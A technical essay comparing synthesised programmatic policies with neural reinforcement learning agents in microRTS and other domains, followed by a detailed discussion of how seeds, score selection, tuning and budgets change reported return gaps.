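Researchers measure a strategy's strength by its winning rate, the percentage of matches it wins, with each draw counted as half a win. When a program plays a network, their winning rates add up to 100, so the return gap (the network's rate minus the program's) is 100 minus twice the program's rate. For example, a program with 2 wins, 1 draw and 7 losses has a winning rate of (2 + 0.5) / 10 × 100 = 25, and the gap is +50.

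A strategy's winning rate depends on its opponents. In an invented example with three strategies, Rush attacks at once with its workers, Expand builds a large economy first, and Defend keeps a small army at home. Rush always beats Expand, Expand always beats Defend, Defend always beats Rush, and two copies of the same strategy draw. The table gives their winning rates over ten matches against two sets of opponents.

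| | Six matches against Expand, two against each of the others | Six matches against Rush, two against each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 70 | 50 |
| Expand | 50 | 30 |
| Defend | 30 | 70 |

Defend moves from last place to first even though its play doesn't change. Similarly, a program that beats one network may lose to another that is no stronger overall.

### How the search finds a strategy

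The programs in these experiments use the Microlanguage, a domain-specific language for the game. A short invented program in its style, with simplified commands, looks like this:

```
for u in my_units:
    u.train("Worker", limit=3)       # only a base can do this
    u.harvest(workers=2)
for u in my_units:
    u.build("Barracks", limit=1)
    u.train("Ranged", limit=10)      # only a barracks can do this
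    u.attack("closest")
```

A unit keeps the first order it receives, so earlier lines have priority. With three workers, two harvest and the third is free to build the barracks. Once the barracks exists, the third worker attacks.

Hill climbing works much as it does in Karel, except that a candidate's score comes from matches, so the search needs an opponent. In the simplest form of self-play, the search looks for a program that beats the latest one. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can repeat the same strategies in a cycle. In its example, rangers guard the gates of a park against poachers. If the rangers guard gate 2, the poachers attack gate 1. The rangers switch to gate 1, the poachers switch to gate 2, and the rangers return to gate 2 without ever guarding both gates.

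Playing against every earlier opponent would force the rangers to guard both, but each candidate would then need many more matches. Local Learner (2L), the method from the same paper, keeps a smaller set of opponents:

1. Search for a program that beats the current set.
2. Play that program against all earlier opponents, including those no longer in the set. If one of them beats it, return that opponent to the set and search again.
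3. Drop redundant opponents. An opponent is redundant if the others in the set already beat every candidate that it beats.
4. Switch sides, so that the next search has to answer the new program too.

For example, a ranger program that guards gates 1 and 2 makes one that guards only gate 2 redundant. In a simulated tournament on seven microRTS maps, 2L's programs had an average winning rate of 72. Their rate was 76 against CoacAI and 66 against Mayari, two human-written competition winners. The tournament did not include any trained networks.

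Random edits often waste matches because they change a program's text without changing its behaviour, as adding "if false, attack" does. In *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, Moraes and Lelis (2024) estimated that 19% of edits have no effect on behaviour. Their method, LISS (library-induced semantic spaces), first runs 2L on a training map and cuts the programs it finds into parts. It runs every part on 400 recorded game states and, when several parts choose the same actions in all of them, keeps only one. When LISS searches on a new map, 80% of its edits insert a part from this library and the rest insert random code. With library parts alone, the share of edits that didn't change behaviour fell to 1%. For the same number of matches, LISS found stronger programs than 2L on five of six maps and did about equally well on the sixth, where a very simple strategy is already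 strong.

### LISS against three competition winners

*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent In Microrts* (Goodfriend, 2024) presented RAISocketAI, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the microRTS competition. Moraes and Lelis played LISS's programs against RAISocketAI, CoacAI and Mayari. The table gives LISS's win rates.

| Map | Against CoacAI | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI | Return gap to RAISocketAI |
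|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoWhereToRun, 9 × 8 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 40.8 | +18 |
| itsNotSafe, 15 × 14 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | −100 |
| letMeOut, 16 × 8 | 72.5 | 88.3 | 60.0 | −20 |
| Barricades, 24 × 24 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 97.5 | −95 |
| Chambers, 32 × 32 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | −100 |
| BloodBath, 64 × 64 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | −100 |
| Average | 62.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 | −66 |

RAISocketAI had trained on only two of these maps, NoWhereToRun and BloodBath. On the other four, Moraes and Lelis used versions of it trained for maps of the same size. LISS searched for a new program on every map. Its winning rate against RAISocketAI averages 89 on those four maps and 70 on the two where the network had trained.

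CoacAI and Mayari were not written for those four maps either, yet CoacAI beat LISS's programs on Barricades and Chambers, where RAISocketAI almost never won. The gaps of −95 and −100 on these maps therefore reflect RAISocketAI's poor transfer more than the strength of LISS's programs. BloodBath is better evidence of the programs' strength, because both sides had prepared for that map.

Moraes and Lelis attribute the network's lead on NoWhereToRun to its control of individual units in combat, which the Microlanguage can't match. A program can order a unit to attack the closest enemy, but has few ways to direct its movements during a fight. If they are right, this is a representation gap. The search may also have missed a better program, and there was no hand-written Microlanguage program to test that possibility.

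For each map, Moraes and Lelis ran LISS six times and kept the program that did best against the other five. This selection favours LISS, though less than choosing the program that did best against RAISocketAI would have. They describe five repetitions of ten matches, which would make every winning rate a whole-number percentage, but the published rates all fit 60 matches, so there may have been six repetitions.

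### InnateCoder against PPO

InnateCoder builds its library from programs written by a language model, as it does for Karel. Moraes and colleagues compared it with PPO on one 16 × 16 map, in the most closely matched of these experiments:

| | InnateCoder | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 15 | 15 |
| Training steps per run | 300 million | 300 million |
| Training time | under 36 hours | about 3 days |
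| Hardware | one processor | processor and graphics card |
| Starting positions learned | both | one |

The PPO agent used GridNet, a network design that produces an order for every cell of the map. Each of the 15 separately trained networks played ten matches against one of the programs. The programs won more than 70% of the 150 matches, which puts the return gap below −40. No network did better than five wins and five losses. With that many training runs, luck is an unlikely explanation for the programs' lead.

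PPO had the advantage of specialising in one starting position, while InnateCoder's programs had to work from either side. But the PPO networks may have been much weaker than the best that PPO can produce. They learned only through self-play, and Moraes and colleagues changed only the training budget and the table of unit properties from the software's published settings. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues later tested a trained GridNet distributed with the same software (*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, 2026). That network, which InnateCoder did not play, ranked above both CoacAI and Mayari on this map.

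InnateCoder's results against RAISocketAI depended heavily on which language model wrote the starting programs. These winning rates are averages over four maps:

| Source of the starting programs | Against CoacAI | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI | Return gap to RAISocketAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 71.3 | 36.3 | +28 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 70.0 | −40 |
| Both | 70.1 | 46.4 | 72.9 | −46 |

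The GPT-4o and Llama versions did about equally well against other synthesised programs, but only the Llama version beat RAISocketAI. Using both models gave the best result against RAISocketAI and the worst against Mayari. Moraes and colleagues point out that self-play prepares a program for opponents written in the same language, and none of the three competition winners is limited to that language. The comparison between versions also includes only nine programs from each. RAISocketAI had a larger training budget than InnateCoder, so more training does not explain the programs' wins.

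### Preparation, time limits and ready-made commands

In these experiments, the search for a program could take as long as it needed on each map, whereas the 2025 competition rules allow one hour on a new map. LISS spends up to 400 seconds on each answer to its current opponents, so an hour would allow nine answers, while InnateCoder's limit of 2,000 seconds would allow only one. PPO's three days of training would not fit in the hour. Results in a competition on hidden maps would therefore depend much more on how well an existing program or network transfers to new maps than the results of these experiments do.

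The time limit on each decision also matters. Goodfriend reports that RAISocketAI regularly beat CoacAI and Mayari in a benchmark "without performance constraints". A large network needs more computation on a larger map, while a short program still needs little. Moraes and Lelis used ordinary processors and do not report a decision limit for their matches. Slow decisions could have contributed to the network's losses on the 64 × 64 map, but Moraes and Lelis's own explanation, poor training on large maps, is just as plausible.

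The Microlanguage also gives the programs skills that a network has to learn. One harvest command makes a worker find resources, walk to them and bring them back, while GridNet has to produce each of those moves. The commands work like a sketch, because people have already solved part of the task. They make it much easier to find programs that build an economy, but also restrict what a program can do in combat. Training a network to choose among the same commands would be one way to separate the effect of the language from that of the policy's form.

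### Who has won the competition

The table lists the winners that research papers identify.

| Year | Winner | Kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | LightRush | human-written script |
| 2020 | CoacAI | human-written program |
| 2021 | Mayari | human-written program |
| 2023 | RAISocketAI | deep reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | TMA | human-written program |

The 2L paper names LightRush as the 2017 winner, but early editions had two or three tracks, and each could have its own winner. The organisers of the MicroRTS AI Competition also list results for 2018, 2019 and 2025, but none for 2022. Goodfriend writes that scripted agents won most of the five editions before RAISocketAI's win.

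Human-written code has won more often than neural networks, and it won again in 2024, after RAISocketAI's win. But none of the winners in the table is a synthesised program. IEEE CoG's *MicroRTS Competition* (2025) planned for only about ten entries and named students and people learning to code as its target audience, so a win is weak evidence of the best that either kind of policy can achieve.

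Claims that synthesised programs lead the field depend on when they were made. In 2023, 2L's programs beat the winners from 2020 and 2021. LISS added RAISocketAI as an opponent in 2024. InnateCoder's 2025 claim to the state of the art rests on the same three champions and leaves out TMA, the 2024 winner. IEEE WCCI's *MicroRTS LLM Competition* (2026) tests language models against six fixed agents, none of them a trained network, so its scores can't be used to compare programs with trained networks.

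### Networks against scripts in October 2026

Leenders and colleagues trained two PPO agents for 240 million steps each. One was an ordinary network, while the other also received named commands, such as "train heavy units" or "add workers", and learned to carry them out. A separate algorithm chose the commands based on what it could observe of the opponent. Like the Microlanguage, this system has readable high-level commands, but here a network produced the orders for individual units.

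Each agent played 100 matches against each of 12 opponents on the same 16 × 16 map that InnateCoder and PPO used. Leenders and colleagues leave draws out of their percentages, but the table counts a draw as half a win to match the other winning rates in this section.

| Opponent | Kind | Used in training | PPO | PPO with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | network | no | 1.5 | 35.0 |
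| TMA | script | yes | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Published GridNet | network | yes | 61.0 | 92.5 |
| ObiBotKenobi | script | no | 54.5 | 97.0 |
| Mayari | script | yes | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| CoacAI | script | yes | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Droplet | scripts with tree search | no | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Aggrobot | script | no | 99.0 | 97.0 |

Both agents also won at least 97% of their matches against four simple rush scripts. Against the three human-written champions, the return gaps were between +90 and +100, reversing the programs' lead in the earlier experiments.

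But those champions were training opponents, and a network can learn a trick that works against only one script. In 99 of its 100 wins over TMA, the ordinary network's workers destroyed the barracks at cycle 405 and the base at cycle 425. The 100 matches played out in only six ways. Similar play led to losses in 98 of 100 matches against RAISocketAI. The scripts that neither agent had trained against are a better test, and the agent with commands won at least 96% of its matches against each of them.

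Its advantage over ordinary PPO did not come from adapting during a match, since one fixed set of commands per opponent worked about as well. The choice of army mattered a great deal, and the better choice depended on the opponent. With ranged units, the same network won every match against CoacAI but only 11% against ObiBotKenobi. With heavy units, it lost every match against CoacAI but scored 58 against ObiBotKenobi.

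Leenders and colleagues also held a tournament among the opponents on three 16 × 16 maps and estimated a single strength score for each one. RAISocketAI, the strongest network, came first, and TMA, the strongest human-written program, came second. By these estimates, RAISocketAI would win about 62% of matches between them, but their margins of error overlap, and TMA ranked higher on one of the maps. A single score also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The two programs appear to be fairly close on these maps.

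The results for the two new agents come from one training run each, on one map and from one side. The side can decide a match, as on this map CoacAI lost all ten matches to a simple worker rush from one side and won all ten from the other. The opponents included no program from 2L, LISS or InnateCoder, so the strongest synthesised programs have yet to play the networks of 2026. The code for LISS and InnateCoder is public, as is that of Leenders and colleagues, so other researchers could run those matches.

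## How evaluation choices change the gap: seeds, selected scores, tuning and budgets

The returns in all five domains depend partly on experimental choices: how many runs to average, which score to report, how much to tune each method and which resources to count. These choices can widen or reverse a return gap without changing the policies, and simple arithmetic is often enough to calculate the effect.

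### How much a few seeds can show

On the unseen TORCS tracks, NDPS succeeded with all three of its seeds. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above 63%, because a method that fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. PROPEL crashed in 1 of 25 runs on G-Track, which is stronger evidence of reliability, but the 95% interval for its crash rate still runs from 0.1% to about 20%. DDPG crashed in 6 of 25 runs on the same track. If the two methods were equally reliable, a split of the seven crashes at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

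Comparing average scores requires a different calculation. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores between runs and Δ the true difference between two methods. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the experiment needs about

runs per method = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives an example in which the standard deviation across runs (σ) is 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point improvement then takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point improvement takes 44, and a 2-point improvement takes 99.

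| Runs per method | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures | Smallest difference in means detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 5 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.3 |
| 25 | 11% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.4 |

The last column is optimistic for the smallest experiments because the formula treats σ as known. Both MuJoCo comparisons of programs with soft branches used three runs per method, which is enough to reliably detect only very large differences.

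*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2017) trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so some splits are bound to look like this. But a published comparison usually has only one group of five for each method, and a reader can't tell whether that group was lucky. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) proposed calculating the number of runs in advance, and pointed out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson et al.'s review had used five seeds or fewer.

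No single number of seeds suits every task. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, the 95% confidence interval for PPO's average return extended about 5% either side of the average on Hopper, but 37% on HalfCheetah. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, the typical interval shrank from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to agree.

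### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five neural algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k. They then drew small samples from these runs to see how much a typical paper's results could vary. They found that it takes 50 to 100 runs to reliably estimate the median score across games, the usual summary, whereas most earlier papers had used three or five.

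They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A single extreme score has little effect on it, and it varies less between samples than the median does. However, the lowest quarter may contain all the failures. DDPG crashed in 24% of its runs on G-Track, so an interquartile mean would discard all six crashes.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend bootstrap intervals, which show how much a result might change with new runs:

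1. From the n scores, draw n at random, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the mean, the interquartile mean or the return gap for this new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

With several tasks, step 1 draws separately within each task. The method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is useful when runs divide into successes and failures, but it can't make up for having very few runs. With three runs, one sample in 27 consists of the lowest score three times. That is more than 2.5% of samples, so the 95% interval for the mean runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetrical around the true mean, all three runs land on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also found in their tests that three runs gave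 intervals that were too narrow.

The confidence interval should be for the gap itself, since two methods can differ clearly even when their separate intervals overlap. When both methods use the same seeds, comparing their scores seed by seed is often more precise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) subtracts one method's score from the other's for each of 50 shared seeds and bootstraps the differences. The subtraction removes luck that affects both methods equally, such as an easy starting position.

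Comparing methods on several tasks also makes false positives more likely. With six independent tasks and no real difference on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 26%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for example by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. The choice of tasks can also change which method wins. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which covers learning from fixed datasets, about a quarter of random ten-dataset benchmarks had a different winner from the full set of 57. The Karel and Atari comparisons mostly use six to ten tasks.

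### Best scores and fresh episodes

A fixed policy's score varies from episode to episode. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 episodes lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the policy's mean, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. A policy that averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 4 will typically have a best score of about 17.5 over 20 episodes.

The best-episode Atari scores of Ahmed and colleagues reflect both program quality and luck, because each of a run's 20 episodes tests a different program. Suppose the programs' true averages vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 3, and luck within an episode adds a standard deviation of 4. Single-episode scores then have a standard deviation of 5 (√(3² + 4²)), and the highest of the 20 is about 59.3 on average. Luck accounts for 16/25 of the excess over 50, so the top-scoring program's true average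 is only about 53.4.

Re-scoring the winning program on new episodes removes the bias, because luck in those episodes had no influence on which program was chosen. Over 100 new episodes, its average will be close to 53.4, with a standard error of 0.4. Taking the median of three seeds, as Ahmed and colleagues do, does not remove the bias, because all three best scores tend to be too high. Using PPO's best episode score would not make the comparison fair either, since a network that plays thousands of episodes has far more chances of a lucky one.

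This kind of selection has reversed a ranking between neural algorithms. CURL's published Atari 100k scores used the maximum over evaluations and placed it above DER, an older algorithm. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far outperformed CURL.

Comparing the best program from a search with the last network from training makes the neural side look worse than it was. PPO's performance often rises and falls during training, and some software returns the last network by default, whereas a program search usually keeps the best program it has found. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of returning the last network on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each. At intervals during training, they tested the current network on five extra episodes and kept the one with the best score, which added about 20%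 overhead. The network they kept was better than the last one in about 66% of comparisons. They measured each network's return from 500 starting positions separate from those used for selection.

### One set of runs with different winners

Even when every run's score is reported accurately, which method ranks higher can depend on how the scores are summarized. In this invented example, each method has eight runs on a task with a maximum score of 100, and a score of 0 means the run failed.

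- Program: 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 95
- Network: 0, 0, 0, 70, 76, 82, 84, 88

| Summary | Program | Network | Return gap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66 | 50 | −16 | program |
| Median | 63 | 73 | +10 | network |
| Interquartile mean | 63 | 57 | −6 | program |
| Best run | 95 | 88 | −7 | program |
| Successful runs only | 66 | 80 | +14 | network |

The mean is the best guide for someone who can train only once. The median doesn't depend on how badly the failed runs did, as long as fewer than half of the runs failed. Here the interquartile mean excludes two of the network's three zeros but includes the third, which is enough to reverse the ranking given by the median. The best run's score depends on the number of runs, so it is comparable only when both methods have the same number.

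The average over successful runs suits someone who can test a policy and train another if it fails, but the failed runs should then count toward the budget. In the example, it takes 1.6 training runs on average to get one usable network. Rajabpour and colleagues give lap times for their cautious TORCS drivers only for the networks that learned the training track. Getting one such network took an average of about 2.3 training runs on G Track 1 and 3.8 on Aalborg. Because Verma and colleagues counted PROPEL's crashes as infinite lap times, they had to report medians instead of means.

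### Tuning the network and designing the language

A network's hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of units in each layer. Henderson and colleagues changed only the policy network's layer sizes and trained each version five times for 2 million steps:

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, layers of 64 and 64 | 2,790 | 2,201 |
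| PPO, layers of 400 and 300 | 61 | −1,180 |
| DDPG, layers of 64 and 64 | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, layers of 400 and 300 | 1,419 | 5,579 |

A program that scored 2,000 on Hopper would trail the smaller PPO network by 790 and beat the larger one by 1,939. Each update changed the larger network's behaviour about 34 times as much as the smaller one's, so the larger network probably did worse because it needed a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on updates. The gap also depends on the software. With two layers of 64 units, DDPG's average return on HalfCheetah ranged from 1,573 to 4,198 across three published implementations.

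Recent experiments also show that tuning can have large effects, though not on every task. In *CRAX*, reducing PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three PPO-based methods on one task from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a rival. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found drastic differences after changing a single default setting. But *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) tried clipping limits from 0.01 to 100 on a pole-balancing task and found none that clearly beat the default. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), tuning made PPO's training steadier but did not improve its policies on the larger problems.

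In the JumpStart experiments, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Extra seeds therefore can't make up for a poor choice of settings. Trying 25 to 50 settings captured most of the available improvement on continuous-control tasks. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recalls that SimPLe appeared to beat the older algorithm Rainbow in published Atari 100k results, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

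For programmatic policies, much of the work equivalent to tuning a network goes into designing the language. People decide which commands, perceptions and controllers a program may use, and sometimes write a sketch or a starting program. Papers often list the network settings tried, but seldom report how many versions of a grammar or prompt came before the final one.

Ahmed and colleagues' published prompt for Atari shows some of this hidden work. It includes a long warning to the language model not to import a particular function, because the resulting error would waste the whole episode. The warning was probably added after earlier runs failed this way, and the 20 episodes counted for each run don't include those failures. The reported runs therefore avoided crashes partly because of work on the prompt.

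A language's designers can also build knowledge of the test tasks into it. If a designer studies Harvester and then adds a command for sweeping a row, the language has in effect been tuned on Harvester. Testing a finished language on tasks its designers hadn't seen would show how much of its advantage carries over.

### A ledger of costs

A method's cost depends on which resources the experimenters count. The following ledger uses invented but plausible figures for a single task:

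| | Neural policy | Distilled program | Program from direct search | Program from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Steps to train the oracle | 0 | 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Program evaluations | 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Language-model calls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Local processor time, including the oracle's | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |

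In the first row, the distilled program appears to use one-fortieth of the resources the network does. With the oracle included, it uses slightly more than the network, as it must if the oracle is that same network. Most of the distilled program's evaluations compare actions with recorded data, which takes processor time but no environment steps. Direct search uses the most steps but only a third of the network's processor time, because short programs run quickly. The language model's program uses few resources in nearly every row, but the table leaves out the provider's computing and the resources used to train the model.

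Failed oracles also increase the amount of training needed. On Alpine-2, 23 of 25 DDPG networks crashed, and the programs distilled from them failed too. At that rate, it would take an average of 12.5 training runs to get one usable oracle.

Counting steps only up to the best episode understates the training budget. Ahmed and colleagues report 25,312 steps for Pong, which covers only the play before the seventh episode, where the score was highest. The run continued to 20 episodes, and they needed all 20 to know that no later episode would beat the seventh. If the other episodes were about as long, the whole run took roughly 84,000 steps, close to the 100,000 in PPO's shorter training run. Their total of 120 language-model calls for six games also leaves out some of the budget, because it covers one run per game while the scores come from three runs per game.

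Tuning can take more steps than any other part of an experiment. In the 2021 Karel experiments, a full LEAPS search on FourCorner could use about three times as many steps as one PPO run. But tuning each network took 720 million steps per task (72 settings × 5 seeds × 2 million steps), more than 100 times as many as the LEAPS search. This comparison leaves out any searches that Trivedi and colleagues used to choose LEAPS's settings. In the later re-test, Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 settings with three seeds each, which took about 22 times as many steps as the 30 final runs.

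Which method scores higher can also depend on the training budget. The Python controllers beat PPO on all six Atari games when PPO had 100,000 steps, but on only three when it had 20 million. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) warns against assuming that neural algorithms keep the same ranking from 100,000 steps to 200 million frames. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) searches for programs that schedule jobs on machines. Its programs outperformed a PPO baseline with 100 training episodes to PPO's 10,000. The experiment tested the programs at five budgets but PPO at only one, so it doesn't show how quickly PPO reached its score.

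### 4,000 trials in an artificial world

One comparison has enough trials to make chance a negligible concern. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt an artificial world from the early 1990s in which simulated creatures on a 100 × 100 grid eat plants, avoid carnivores and can hide in trees. The creatures learn during their lives and pass on inherited traits with random mutations. A trial ends when every creature has died or after 2,000 steps, and its score is the number of steps the population survived.

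The neural creatures choose their moves with a network that has no hidden layer. A second, inherited network rates the current situation, and learning makes moves that raise the rating more likely. The programmatic creatures use a soft decision list with two rules. Each rule has preferences among the moves and a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on a weighted sum of the 28 inputs. The gates blend the rules, much like the soft branches in the MuJoCo programs. If the gates are 0.7 and 0.5, the first rule gets a weight of 0.7 and the second gets 0.5 of the remaining 0.3, or 0.15.

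Each of the eight strategies had 4,000 trials with the same set of seeds:

| | Mean survival (steps) | Median | Trials that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, learning and evolution | 1,277 | 1,124 | 23% |
| Program, learning only | 1,149 | 980 | 14% |
| Network, learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 12% |
| Network, learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 9% |
| Program, evolution only | 1,013 | 891 | 6% |
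| Network, fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 766 | 3% |
| Network, evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2% |

With learning and evolution, the return gap is −202 steps (95% interval −223 to −180). A log-rank test, which compares the two survival curves over the whole trial, gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁷². The 2,000-step limit probably makes the program's advantage look smaller, because more of its populations were still alive at that point.

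But the narrow interval applies only to these settings. Both kinds of policy used a learning rate of 0.05, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not report tuning it. The same rate can be too high for one form of policy and too low for another. With evolution alone, the network did worse than a random walk and networks whose weights never changed, so its settings may have been poor. The programmatic creatures also used a decision list to rate their situation and a modified learning rule, so the experiment changed more than the form of the policy.

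Trial scores had a standard deviation of about 490 steps, so by the formula above, fewer than 100 trials per method would have been enough to detect a difference of 202 steps. With 100 trials per setting, the same 4,000 trials could have tested 40 settings for the network. The network also had no hidden layer, which makes it far simpler than those used in deep reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence of how larger networks would compare.

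### Conditions of a fair comparison

An experiment can't equalise everything at once, since equal environment steps usually mean unequal processor time. Someone choosing a controller for practical use may care only about its performance and total cost, wherever its knowledge came from. To find out whether code or network weights are the better form for a policy, an experiment would need to meet stricter conditions:

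1. **Same task.** Both policies receive the same observations, reward and environment settings. Sparse observations in Karel and a cautious reward in TORCS helped to turn failing networks into successful ones. Even software defaults can differ. Castro notes that two common Atari libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and two others don't.
2. **Same help.** If the program starts from a hand-written controller or uses ready-made commands, a network gets them too.
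3. **Equal tuning.** Each side tries a similar number of settings, and the designers fix the language and the prompt before they see the test tasks.
4. **Same selection rule.** Both sides choose their final policy on one set of episodes and score it on another. After tuning, the final runs use new seeds.
5. **Enough runs, all reported.** The researchers choose the number of runs from the smallest difference that matters to them. They publish the failure rate beside the average, with an interval for the gap.
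6. **Full costs at several budgets.** The ledger includes tuning, failed runs and the oracle's training, and both methods have scores at each budget.
7. **A score that reflects the skill.** Where a robot earns a bonus for staying upright, for example, the results also give the distance it walked.
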